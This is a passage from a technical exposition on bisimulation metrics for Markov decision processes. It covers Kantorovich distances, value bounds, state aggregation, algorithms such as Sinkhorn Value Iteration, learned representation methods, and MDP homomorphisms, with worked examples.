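For example, suppose a machine has no wear, light wear or heavy wear. Neighbouring levels are at distance 1, and no wear is at distance 2 from heavy wear. Let p put probability ½ on each of none and light, and q put ½ on each of light and heavy. One transport plan leaves the half unit at light in place and moves the half unit at none to heavy, for a total of ½ · 2 = 1. In the dual form, the function with values 2, 1 and 0 on none, light and heavy also gives ½ · 2 − ½ · 0 = 1. Because the two values are equal, both the plan and the function are optimal, and the distance between p and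 q is 1.

If p and q each put all their probability on one state, only one coupling exists, and K_d(p, q) is the distance between the two states. K_d(p, q) is zero exactly when some coupling gives positive probability only to pairs at distance zero. By the earlier argument about couplings, this happens exactly when p and q give the same probability to every class of states at distance zero from one another.

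### The metric for MDPs

Ferns, Panangaden and Doina Precup brought the idea to MDPs. The finite case is the subject of Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004. A year later the same three extended the metric to continuous state spaces in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012). The bisimulation metric d is the solution of

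d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

To show that there is exactly one solution, let F(d) be the function on pairs of states that the right-hand side defines. If d is a pseudometric, so is F(d). Suppose two pseudometrics d and d′ differ by at most δ on every pair of states. A plan that is optimal under d′ moves one unit of probability in total, so its expected distance under d is at most δ greater than under d′. The same holds with d and d′ exchanged. So K_d and K_{d′} differ by at most δ, and F(d) and F(d′) differ by at most γδ.

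F is therefore a contraction, like the operator in value iteration. Repeatedly applying F, starting with distance zero for every pair, converges to the unique solution. If rewards for the same action never differ by more than B between states, no distance exceeds B/(1 − γ), and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿB/(1 − γ). Panangaden reports that Ferns and Precup showed bisimulation metrics to be the value functions of a suitably defined MDP.

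The solution is zero exactly on bisimilar states, which takes two short arguments.

- Suppose d(s, t) = 0. Then for every action the rewards in s and t agree and the Kantorovich distance of the next states is zero. So s and t have the same probability of entering each class of states at distance zero. This makes "being at distance zero" a bisimulation, and s and t are bisimilar.
- Suppose s and t are bisimilar, and that some round of the iteration gives distance zero to all bisimilar pairs, as the starting round does. The rewards agree, and some coupling of the next states uses only bisimilar pairs, so it costs nothing. The next round therefore also gives (s, t) distance zero, and so does the limit.

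Some definitions multiply reward differences by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances at or below 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The resulting distances are 1 − γ times the ones here.

### Why total variation will not do

Total variation, a simpler distance between distributions p and q, is half the sum of |p(u) − q(u)| over all states u. It equals the Kantorovich distance when every pair of different states is at distance 1, so it does not depend on how similar different states are.

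In the four-state machine with reliable repairs, new and good are bisimilar. But the next-state distributions for running the machine from these two states share only a probability of 1/4 on left wear, so the total variation distance between them is 3/4. A metric based on total variation would therefore place two bisimilar states far apart.

We can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of bisimulation classes instead of single states. Ferns and colleagues consider such a metric, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and is quick to calculate once the classes are known. But a small change in the probabilities can split the classes and change the metric sharply. If repairs to the right bearing fail once in a thousand times, no two of the four states are bisimilar, and the total variation over classes jumps from 0 to 3/4. With γ = 1/2, the Kantorovich version gives a distance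 of 0.008 between left and right, slightly more than the gap of 0.006 between their optimal values, and a distance of 0.0013 between new and good.

The metric d depends continuously on the rewards and probabilities. Ferns and colleagues prove that if two MDPs have the same states, actions and rewards, and each next-state distribution differs by at most η in total variation, then the distance between any two states differs by at most 2Bγη/(1 − γ)². For the failing repairs, this bound is 0.048. The bound is much weaker when γ is close to 1 because of the factor (1 − γ)² in the denominator.

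One experiment compared the Kantorovich and total variation metrics on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, merging cells whose distance fell within a tolerance. When γ was small, the two metrics gave similar results. When γ was large, merging with the total variation metric went abruptly from no cells to all cells as the tolerance grew, while merging with the Kantorovich metric was gradual. The total variation metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

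### Distance bounds the difference in value

The main reason to use d in planning is that

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The dual form gives a proof by value iteration. The first values, V₀, are all zero, so they satisfy the bound. Suppose |V_k(u) − V_k(v)| ≤ d(u, v) for all u and v. Then V_k is one of the functions f that the dual form allows, so for every action a,

Σ_u (P(u | s, a) − P(u | t, a)) V_k(u) ≤ K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)).

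The same holds with s and t exchanged. For each action a, the expression that value iteration maximises, R(s, a) + γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) V_k(u), therefore differs from its counterpart for t by at most |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| plus γ times the Kantorovich distance. This sum is at most d(s, t), so the maxima over actions also differ by at most d(s, t). Hence V_{k+1} satisfies the bound too, and so does the limit V∗.

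The argument also works for each action separately. Let Q∗(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Then |Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t). An agent that takes the best action for t once in s, and acts optimally afterwards, therefore loses at most 2d(s, t) in value. The bounds remain valid if the metric uses a discount factor larger than γ.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a state called "rich" gives reward 1 per step forever, while a state called "poor" gives reward 0 forever. The states s and t each have one action, which gives reward 0. The action leads to rich with probability p from s and p + 0.01 from t, and otherwise to poor.

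The distance x between rich and poor satisfies x = 1 + 0.9x, so x = 10. Iterating from zero gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and takes 44 rounds to come within 0.1 of 10. The optimal transport plan between the next-state distributions of s and t leaves as much probability in place as possible and moves 0.01 from poor to rich, so the distance between the distributions is 0.01 · 10 = 0.1. Therefore d(s, t) = 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09.

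The values are V∗(rich) = 10, V∗(poor) = 0, V∗(s) = 9p and V∗(t) = 9p + 0.09. The gap between V∗(s) and V∗(t) is also 0.09, so the bound is tight. Here the value function attains the maximum in the dual form.

### What a large or small distance leaves open

A large distance doesn't imply a large difference in value. Let two states both offer "work", which gives reward 1 and leaves the state unchanged, and "quit", which ends the process. Quitting gives reward 0 in one state and −100 in the other. With γ = 0.9, both states have the optimal value 10, because an optimal agent never quits. But the maximum over actions includes quitting, so their distance is 100. For the same reason, the states H and T in the coin-guessing game are at distance 1, although both have the value 1 and differ only in which guess is right. The lax metric, which corresponds to MDP homomorphisms, removes the part of this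 problem that comes from action names.

A small distance also does not guarantee similar values under every policy. The two worn states of the three-state machine are at distance zero when repairs are reliable, but with γ = 1/2 the policy that repairs only left wear gives them values about 5.5 apart.

Panangaden credits Pablo Castro with adapting bisimulation metrics to particular policies. Fixing a policy π leaves one action in each state, and the definition then becomes

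d^π(s, t) = |R(s, π(s)) − R(t, π(t))| + γ K_{d^π}(P(· | s, π(s)), P(· | t, π(t))).

This is the bisimulation metric of an MDP with a single action, whose optimal value function is V^π, so the earlier proof gives |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t). For the policy that neglects right wear, the on-policy distance between the two worn states is 12, which is larger than that gap. The two states that differ only in the cost of quitting have on-policy distance zero if the policy always chooses to work.

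The on-policy metric changes whenever the policy does, though, so the distances keep shifting while an agent is still learning. It also doesn't show which actions to take. Under the policy that always guesses correctly, the distance between H and T is zero, but using the guess from one state in the other loses the game.

Discounting can also hide differences that appear late. Suppose one machine runs forever, while another fails for good with probability 0.001 at each step. Both pay 1 per step while they run and nothing after a failure. With γ = 0.9, a running state and a failed state are at distance 10, the largest possible. The two machines' running states are at distance x, where x = 0.9(0.999x + 0.001 · 10), so x is about 0.089. By this measure the machines are nearly identical, yet the second is certain to fail eventually and has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

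The value bound holds here, since the values are 10 and about 9.911. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of less than 0.00003, so failures that far ahead barely affect the value. With a large enough γ, those failures matter more and the two values are no longer close.

| γ | Largest possible distance | Distance between the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 |
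| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |

A specification such as "the machine never fails" has no discount, so a small d does not show that it carries over from one machine to the other. Setting the discount to 1 in the real-valued logic detects the failure. If a failed machine can do no further action, the formula that allows k more steps has the value 1 for the safe machine and 0.999ᵏ for the other, and the difference approaches 1 as k grows. But any nonzero chance of failure, even one in a billion per step, also moves the distance from 0 to 1, so the metric loses its main advantage over exact bisimulation. Desharnais and colleagues also give their procedure for calculating distances only for discounts below 1. To compare long-run behaviour, they define a separate asymptotic distance that ignores how two processes begin.

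### Merging states within ε

A small distance does justify merging states when the aim is to approximate optimal values. Ferns and colleagues choose some seed states and group every other state with a seed at most ε away, adding seeds until every state has a block. Each block of the merged model receives the average rewards and transition probabilities of its states. Let W(B) be the optimal value of block B in the merged model. Then every state s in B satisfies

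|V∗(s) − W(B)| ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

To see why, let e be the largest error over all states. In the merged model, the value of action a in block B is the average, over states u in B, of the reward R(u, a) plus the discounted expected W of the next block. Replacing W with V∗ changes this average by at most γe and turns it into the average of Q∗(u, a) over B. Any two states in B are at most 2ε apart, since both are within ε of the seed, so the average differs from Q∗(s, a) by at most 2ε. Hence e ≤ 2ε + γe, which gives the bound.

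A sharper version replaces 2ε with the average distance from a state to the members of its block, itself included. Merging the states s and t that lead to rich and poor makes this average 0.045 for each, so the bound on the error is 0.045/(1 − 0.9) = 0.45. The true error is 0.045, because the merged state leads to rich with probability p + 0.005. The bound is ten times too large because it allows for a new error at every step, while this process passes through the merged state only once. On the grid, the bound followed the shape of the true error as ε varied but became looser as γ grew.

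The metric also avoids the problem in Even-Dar and Mansour's example, where spreading the probability over n next states hides the difference between a large reward and none. The optimal transport plan has to move all the probability from rewarding states to worthless ones. If the rewarding states give a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the transport distance is 10 for every n, so no small ε merges the two states being compared.

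Different seeds can still give different partitions for the same ε. A regular partition is enough for a continuous example from Ferns and colleagues, in which the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. In state x, one action gives a reward of 1 − x and moves to a uniformly random state, while the other gives a reward of x and stays in x. Solving the fixed-point equation gives d(x, y) = |x − y|/(1 − γ). No two states are bisimilar, so exact minimisation merges nothing. With γ = 0.9, if the interval is cut into 1,000 equal pieces, states in the same piece are at most 0.01 apart under d. The merged model has 1,000 states and an error of at most 0.1 in values that go up to 10.

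## Computing and learning bisimulation metrics

The fixed-point iteration used to prove that the bisimulation metric exists also computes it. Each round solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action, and these problems take up nearly all the computing time.

In an MDP with 1,000 states, 4 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, no distance exceeds 10. The error after n rounds is at most 10 · 0.9ⁿ, so an error of 0.001 takes 88 rounds. With 499,500 pairs of different states and 4 actions, each round has 1,998,000 transport problems, or about 176 million over 88 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy would take 1,146 rounds.

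*Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2006) gives a worst-case time proportional to n³ log n for one transport problem over n states. For 1,000 states that is about ten billion steps, ignoring constant factors. At a billion steps per second, 176 million such problems would take more than 50 years. But if every action leads to at most four states, each transport plan has at most 16 entries, and an ordinary computer can do the whole calculation.

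Solving the MDP itself is much cheaper, since a sweep of value iteration needs at most four million multiplications here. The metric can't be easier to calculate than the optimal values in general, as Ferns and Precup, in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, point out. Suppose no reward is negative, and add a state z that gives reward 0 forever. Since z always leads to itself, there is only one coupling of its next state with that of any other state s. The fixed-point equation becomes

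d(s, z) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) d(u, z) ],

which is the Bellman equation, so d(s, z) = V∗(s). The metric pays for itself only if someone uses the distances repeatedly or for something other than solving that one MDP.

### Early run times

Ferns and colleagues timed several methods on three grid worlds, in which a state is a position and a direction, and on a model of a robot that fetches coffee. One method reuses the transport plans from the previous round as starting points. Another replaces each next-state distribution with ten samples from it, pairs the two sets of samples one to one to minimize the total distance between pairs, and averages the resulting distances over 30 runs. The table gives the running times in seconds for γ = 0.9.

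| Model | States | Exact | Exact, reusing plans | Sampling | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 36 | 41 | 15 | 85 | 0.3 |
| coffee robot | 64 | 1,024 | failed | 762 | 3.4 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 100 | failed | failed | 627 | 5.7 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 196 | failed | failed | 2,409 | 42 |

Ferns and colleagues preferred sampling because merging states by the sampled distances gave almost the same errors in value as merging by the exact ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the coffee robot problem has actions with random effects. In the grids, every action has a single certain outcome, so all ten samples are the true next state and the sampled distances equal the exact ones.

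The failures on the larger grids are also weak evidence of how difficult those problems are. When outcomes are deterministic, there is only one coupling to consider, so no solver is needed.

### How hard the exact problem is

For Markov chains, which have no actions to choose between, Chen, van Breugel and Worrell proved in 2012 that an algorithm can solve the fixed-point equations in polynomial time. They described the distances by a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and used it only for the proof. The program is far too large to write down because it has one constraint for every coupling of next states.

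An MDP adds a maximum over actions, which makes the distance larger, to the minimum over couplings, which makes it smaller. For a fixed γ, the basic iteration still reaches any given accuracy in polynomial time, because it needs a modest number of rounds and each transport problem takes polynomial time. Ferns and Precup conjecture that calculating the metric is in the same polynomial-time class as calculating optimal values. They propose to prove this by showing that only polynomially many couplings need checking.

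### Couplings as choices

The conjecture is based on a result that shows the metric is an optimal value function. Choosing one coupling K_a(s, t) of the two next-state distributions for every pair of states (s, t) and every action a gives an MDP whose states are pairs. Taking action a in (s, t) gives the reward |R(s, a) − R(t, a)|, and the next pair is drawn from K_a(s, t). In effect, this MDP runs two copies of the original model under the same actions, and its reward is the absolute difference between their rewards.

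Ferns and Precup prove that the bisimulation metric d is the smallest optimal value function over all choices of couplings K. Let T_K(d) be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for K, with d in place of the value function. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest expected distance under any coupling, so d ≤ T_K(d) for every K. Applying T_K repeatedly to d gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to the optimal value function for K, so d is at most that function. If K consists of optimal couplings for d, then d = T_K(d), so d is the optimal value function for K. For continuous state spaces, which their theorem covers, the hard part is showing that one can select optimal couplings measurably.

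Every coupling therefore gives an upper bound on the metric, even a badly chosen one. The simplest is the independent coupling, in which each copy's next state is sampled without reference to the other's.

In a Markov chain, the only choice left is the coupling, so the couplings become the actions. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, which comes from earlier work by Moulos on transport between chains. Two chains run side by side, and a controller picks a coupling at each step. The cost of being in states x and y is the difference between their rewards, and the bisimulation metric is the least expected discounted cost that the controller can achieve.

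The controller may not use information from the future. In the earlier example, s moves to t₁ or t₂, which lead to rewards of 1 or 2 forever, while s′ moves to a single state t′ and the split comes a step later. A controller that knew the future could match every run from s with a run from s′ that has exactly the same rewards, so these two trace equivalent states would be at distance zero. Calo and colleagues therefore require a bicausal coupling, in which the next state of each chain depends only on the past of both. Such a coupling pairs t′ with t₁ or t₂ before the later split, so the rewards differ half the time. With γ = 1/2, the distance between s and s′ is 1/4.

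### Sinkhorn Value Iteration

Calo and colleagues turn the controller's problem into a linear program of finite size. Its unknowns are the discounted frequencies μ(x, y, x′, y′) with which the pair (x, y) occurs and (x′, y′) follows it. They call μ an occupancy coupling. Three sets of linear constraints hold exactly when μ comes from a valid choice of couplings:

- the frequency with which the process leaves each pair equals γ times the frequency with which it enters the pair, plus a term for the starting pair,
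- from every pair, the first chain moves with its own transition probabilities, and
- from every pair, the second chain does too.

The cost is linear in μ. But for two chains of 1,000 states each, the program has 10¹² unknowns, and standard solvers are slow on even moderately large transport problems.

Their algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, adapts a method for ordinary transport problems that corrects the two marginals of a plan in turn. It can start from the independent couplings, and each iteration has three steps:

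1. Estimate the future cost Q of each move from (x, y) to (x′, y′), by applying an operator like that of value iteration m times.
2. Multiply the current probability of each move by exp(−ηQ), where η is a step size, so that expensive moves become less likely.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that one chain moves as it should. Odd iterations correct the first chain and even iterations the second.

A final rounding step corrects the remaining mismatch, and the algorithm calculates the cost of the resulting coupling. Since this coupling is valid, its cost is never below the true distance.

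If no cost exceeds C, the theorem guarantees an overestimate of at most ε after 324 C² log(|X||Y|) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) iterations, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states. For two chains of 1,000 states with C = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 45 billion iterations. The theorem proves convergence but does not predict the running time. It also assumes that the first step is exact, which would require unlimited m, though in the experiments m = 1 worked about as well as larger values.

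The measured speed is more encouraging. On randomly generated chains, the new method was up to ten times faster than two earlier methods that solve a new transport problem for each pair of states in every round. The tests used three values of γ and five instances of each size. One of the earlier methods was sometimes competitive when γ was small, but its settings were harder to tune.

Calo and colleagues attribute most of the gain to keeping the couplings from one iteration to the next, much as Ferns and colleagues reused their plans in 2006. They add that the older methods become competitive if their couplings are kept too. Each iteration takes time proportional to n⁴ for two chains of n states. If each state has at most S possible successors, this falls to n²S². For 1,000 states with four successors each, that is a drop from a trillion steps to 16 million.

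These methods apply to Markov chains, so they compute the on-policy metric of an MDP but not the original metric, which takes a maximum over actions.

### Distances from samples

Sinkhorn Value Iteration needs the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance from observed transitions alone. Its method removes the probabilities from the linear program by using the fact that, once we know the first chain's current state x, the second chain's current state y gives no further information about the first chain's next state x′. The frequency of x, x′ and y together is therefore the frequency of the transition from x to x′ times the probability of y given x. We can estimate the transition frequency from samples. To draw a sample, we can run the chain from its start, stop after each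 step with probability 1 − γ, and keep the last transition.

Their algorithm, SOMCOT, uses one transition from each chain per iteration. It lowers the cost of the current coupling while raising penalties on the constraints it violates. It reaches accuracy ε after a number of iterations that grows as |X||Y|(|X| + |Y|)/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors, and each iteration takes time proportional to |X|²|Y|². Ignoring constants, two chains of ten states with ε = 0.1 require 200,000 iterations of 10,000 steps each. At the same accuracy, two chains of 1,000 states require 200 billion iterations of 10¹² steps each. According to Calo and colleagues, no earlier method had such a guarantee, but the amount of computation limits SOMCOT to small models.

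### Learned distances and what each gave up

A robot that sees the world through a camera has no list of states to iterate over. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning therefore train an encoder φ, a neural network that turns each observation x into a vector φ(x), so that distances between vectors approximate a bisimulation metric. The usual training loss takes two past transitions with rewards r₁ and r₂ and makes

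‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ close to |r₁ − r₂| + γD,

where D is an estimated distance between the next vectors. The encoder's own output appears on both sides, as the current distances do in the basic iteration.

The first simplification was to drop the maximum over actions, which is intractable when actions are continuous, as with the forces on a robot's joints. Castro's 2020 on-policy metric considers only the current policy's behavior, so it bounds differences in value for that policy alone. His paper dealt with deterministic MDPs, where there is no transport problem to solve.

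Deep Bisimulation Control (DBC), by Amy Zhang and colleagues, also from 2020, allows random transitions. A second network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next vector. In place of the Kantorovich distance, DBC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and then takes a square root, because for two Gaussians with independent coordinates it has a simple formula:

√(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²),

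where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. This gives up everything about a distribution except those two summaries. Suppose the next state of one machine has 1 or 3 units of wear with equal probability, while that of another has 0, 2 or 4 units with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives 0, although the Kantorovich distance is 1 when a unit of wear counts as 1.

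Castro and colleagues introduced MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", in 2021. It replaces the coupling that minimizes expected distance with the independent one, so D is the distance between two sampled next vectors and no transition model is needed. Since the independent coupling is a valid coupling, the MICo distance is never smaller than the on-policy metric, and it still bounds the difference in value. But a state can have a positive distance from itself.

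The engineer's two-state machine shows how large that distance can be. Under the optimal policy, with γ = 1/2, let x be the MICo distance from good to itself, y the distance from good to worn, and z the distance from worn to itself. Then

- x = ½(¼x + ½y + ¼z),
- y = 15 + ½(½x + ½y), and
- z = ½x.

The solution is x = 48/7, y = 156/7 and z = 24/7, or about 6.9, 22.3 and 3.4. The on-policy metric gives 0, 20 and 0. Two copies of a good machine are at distance 6.9 only because one may wear out while the other doesn't.

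Two methods from 2022 build on MICo. SimSR measures the distance between two vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is always zero between a vector and itself and never exceeds 2, so it can't represent the true MICo distances of the two-state machine. RAP corrects an error in any method that compares sampled rewards. If a policy chooses with equal probability between an action worth 0 and one worth 1, two rewards sampled from the same state differ by ½ on average, although the difference in expected reward is zero. RAP estimates the variance of the rewards and subtracts its effect.

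### Collapse and explosion

Sparse rewards cause a different problem. If nearly all sampled rewards are 0, the loss only requires the distance between two vectors to equal γ times the distance between the vectors for the next observations. An encoder that maps every observation to the same vector satisfies this perfectly, even though it discards everything the agent needs. The true metric can also be close to 0 between different states. In a corridor of 100 cells, with γ = 0.9, a policy that always walks right and a single reward of 1 on leaving the last cell, the on-policy distance between the first two cells is only 0.00006.

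The opposite failure is that distances grow without limit. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the transition model overstates the distance between next vectors by 2%. Where rewards don't differ, each round can multiply the distances by 0.99 · 1.02 = 1.0098, which doubles them about every 71 rounds. The true metric never exceeds the largest reward difference divided by 1 − γ, but the loss doesn't enforce this bound.

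Mete Kemertas and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong studied both failures in 2021 and proposed a modified DBC. It stops the explosion by limiting the size of the vectors in line with the bound on the true metric. To counter collapse, it adds intrinsic rewards, which the agent earns for something other than the task, and trains the encoder to retain enough information to infer which action led from one observation to the next. With these changes, the distances no longer reflect the task's reward alone, so they may separate states that are bisimilar for the original task.

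### A test of five methods

Most papers on these methods reported how much reward the agent earned, usually on simulated robots with video playing in the background. An agent can earn more for many reasons, including the other training losses and the way the vectors are normalised, which also differed between methods. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*.

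They model each observation as a combination of a task-relevant state s and noise ξ, such as a moving background. The noise changes on its own, whatever the agent does, and doesn't affect rewards or s. Two observations with the same s are then bisimilar, so the original metric puts them at distance zero and filters out the noise. The on-policy metric may not, even for an optimal policy. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, another gives 1/γ one step later, and no further rewards follow either. Both are optimal, so an optimal policy could choose between them by the background colour. Two observations that differ only in that colour, but for which the policy picks different actions, are then at an on-policy distance of 1 + γ · 1/γ = 2.

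The study compares DBC, its normalised version, MICo, RAP and SimSR with two baselines. The first is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from rewards alone and that all the other methods build on. The second, DeepMDP, adds two losses to SAC but uses no distances. The reward-prediction loss trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the reward from the vector, and the self-prediction loss does the same for the next vector.

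There were 370 task configurations, which combine simulated robot tasks with different kinds of noise. In 230 of them the agent received measurements such as joint positions with random numbers added, and in 140 it received images. To measure how well an encoder filters noise, Luo and colleagues introduce the denoising factor,

(N − P)/(N + P),

where P is the average distance between the vectors of two observations with the same s but different noise, and N is the average distance between those of two observations drawn at random. It is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise entirely and 0 for one that places the two kinds of pairs equally far apart. If P = 1 and N = 4, it is 0.6.

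SimSR did best on the tasks with measurements, in both reward and denoising, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC, the method papers most often use for comparison, was consistently the worst. The baselines SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both kinds of task. For both baselines, greyscale video backgrounds, the customary test, were hardly more difficult than a clean background. Independent random noise in every background pixel was the hardest image setting.

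Luo and colleagues then looked for the source of SimSR's advantage on six tasks with measurements. Removing self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR made it perform much worse. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Averaging their scores over the six tasks, where the maximum is 1,000, gives the following results.

| Method | Metric loss | Without layer normalisation | With it |
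|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC, normalised | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation does not improve SimSR, perhaps because SimSR already fixes the length of its vectors. DeepMDP gains the most from layer normalisation and catches up with SimSR without using a metric loss.

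Rewards alone can't show what the metric loss contributes, because each agent collects different data. Luo and colleagues therefore used an "isolated" setting, in which a SAC agent collects the data and a separate encoder learns from it without influencing the agent. Encoders that learned only from a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder that learned only from self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not raise the denoising factor. MICo's factor stayed fairly low, as expected from its positive self-distances. The metric loss thus added little to self-prediction, and much of the gain that earlier papers had credited to the distances came from self-prediction and normalisation.

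These results don't affect the theorem that distance bounds the difference in value, which holds for the exact metric. All five methods approximate the on-policy metric or MICo, using rewards from a replay buffer of data collected by earlier versions of the policy. It remains unknown how an encoder close to the original metric would perform. The study also left out the intrinsic rewards and action inference of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, so it doesn't test their remedy for collapse. It used one base algorithm and continuous-control tasks, mostly locomotion.

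The success of DeepMDP even supports the use of bisimulation as an equivalence. If a network can predict the reward and the distribution of the next vector exactly from φ(x) and the action, then two observations with the same vector have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each vector under every action. Sharing a vector is therefore a bisimulation. The experiments only call into question the extra value of training for graded distances.

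An encoder that maps all observations to one vector satisfies the exact self-prediction condition, but the isolated encoders that learned from self-prediction alone did not collapse in this way. The study follows the common practice of holding the target vector fixed during each update, and this or something else in the training process must have prevented the collapse.

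## MDP homomorphisms and lifted policies

In the coin-guessing game, bisimulation separates the states H and T only because the winning guess has a different name in each. An MDP homomorphism avoids this by letting action names change from state to state. Ravindran and Barto (2001) introduced the notion in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* to extend Dean and Givan's minimisation. They started from the homomorphisms that Hartmanis and Stearns had used to minimise finite automata.

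A homomorphism from an MDP M to an MDP M′ consists of a map f from the states of M onto the states of M′ and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions available in s onto those available in f(s). "Onto" (or surjective) means that every state and action of M′ has at least one counterpart in M. For every state s, action a and state t′ of M′, the maps must satisfy

- R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a), and
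- P′(t′ | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(t | s, a), where the sum runs over all t with f(t) = t′.

If no g_s changes a name, these are the conditions for an ordinary bisimulation quotient.

In the seen-coin model, f can send H and T to a single state "coin". In H, the map g_H renames heads as "right" and tails as "wrong", and in T, g_T does the reverse. At the start and after the end, both guesses have the same effect, so g can send them to a single action. This reduces the model from four states and eight state-action pairs to three states and four pairs.

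Ravindran develops the framework at length in his dissertation, *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto extend it to semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions can take different amounts of time.

### Values and lifted policies

Let Q∗(s, a) again be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. A homomorphism preserves it:

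Q∗(s, a) = Q′∗(f(s), g_s(a)).

The proof uses the same induction over value iteration as for bisimilar states, but it must also match the maximum over actions in t with the maximum in f(t). Suppose the claim holds for the action values Q_k after k sweeps. Since g_t maps the actions of t onto those of f(t), max_b Q_k(t, b) equals the corresponding maximum in f(t). Grouping next states by their image under f and applying the two equations then gives the claim for the next sweep and, in the limit, for Q∗. Taking the maximum over actions gives V∗(s) = V′∗(f(s)).

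The proof fails if g_t is not onto. M′ could then offer an action that is worth more than anything available in M.

To use a policy π′ of the reduced model in the original one, we have to translate its actions back. Write π′(a′ | s′) for the probability that π′ takes a′ in s′. Ravindran and Barto define the lifted policy by

π↑(a | s) = π′(g_s(a) | f(s)) / n,

where n is the number of actions in s that have the same new name as a. For example, if π′ always takes an action that stands for two actions in s, the lifted policy takes each with probability 1/2. Equal shares are only a convention that makes the lifted policy unique. Any other division works if the shares add up to the probability that π′ gives.

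If π′ is optimal in the image MDP, the lifted policy is optimal in the original MDP. In f(s), π′ takes only actions whose value equals V′∗(f(s)). Every action a that the lifted policy takes in s therefore has Q∗(s, a) = V′∗(f(s)) = V∗(s), so a is optimal.

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, proved that this also holds for every other policy, so the value of π↑ at s equals the value of π′ at f(s) however bad π′ is. The proof uses the same induction, with the average under the policy in place of the maximum. The reduced model can therefore also be used to compare two mediocre policies correctly. As with bisimulation, this covers only policies that treat merged states alike, here after renaming actions.

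### A grid with a mirror

Ravindran and Barto illustrate the advantage of homomorphisms over bisimulation with a symmetric grid. In a 5 × 5 example, cells are numbered (column, row) from the south-west corner, so (3, 1) is in the third column of the bottom row. The agent can move east, north, west or south, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. The goal is the north-east corner, (5, 5). Every step taken from the goal earns 1 and leaves the agent there, and all other steps earn 0. With γ = 0.9, a cell d moves from the goal has optimal value 10 · 0.9ᵈ.

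Reflection in the diagonal through the goal exchanges (x, y) with (y, x), east with north, and west with south. The reduced grid keeps the cells on and below the diagonal, and the maps are as follows.

| Cell s | f(s) | East becomes | North becomes | West becomes | South becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below the diagonal | s | east | north | west | south |
| above the diagonal | mirror image of s | north | east | south | west |
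| on the diagonal | s | east | east | west | west |

For example, north from (1, 3) leads to (1, 4), whose mirror image is (4, 1). In the reduced grid, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), north becomes east, and east from (3, 1) does lead to (4, 1).

The 5 diagonal cells remain separate states and the other 20 merge into 10 pairs, so the 25 states become 15 and the 100 state-action pairs become 50. If the reduced policy moves east from (3, 1), the lifted policy moves east from (3, 1) and north from (1, 3). If the reduced policy moves east from a diagonal cell, the lifted policy moves east or north with probability 1/2 each.

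Ordinary bisimulation merges no cells here. Moving east twice and then north four times leads from (3, 1) to the goal, but from (1, 3) to (3, 5), so the same sequence of actions earns different rewards. For any two different cells, some shortest route to the goal from one of them does not reach it from the other.

No homomorphism reduces the grid below 15 states. Cells at different distances from the goal have different optimal values. Cells at the same distance differ either in whether they border a wall or in whether one move can lead to a cell that does.

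### Symmetries and the cost of finding reductions

The reflection is an automorphism, a homomorphism from an MDP to itself in which f and every g_s are one to one. Automorphisms can be combined and reversed, so they form a group, called the symmetry group of the MDP. The orbit of a state-action pair under a group of symmetries is the set of pairs that those symmetries can map it to. Merging the pairs in each orbit always gives a homomorphism. If the goal were the centre of the grid, four rotations and four reflections would be symmetries, and merging their orbits would reduce the 25 states to 6.

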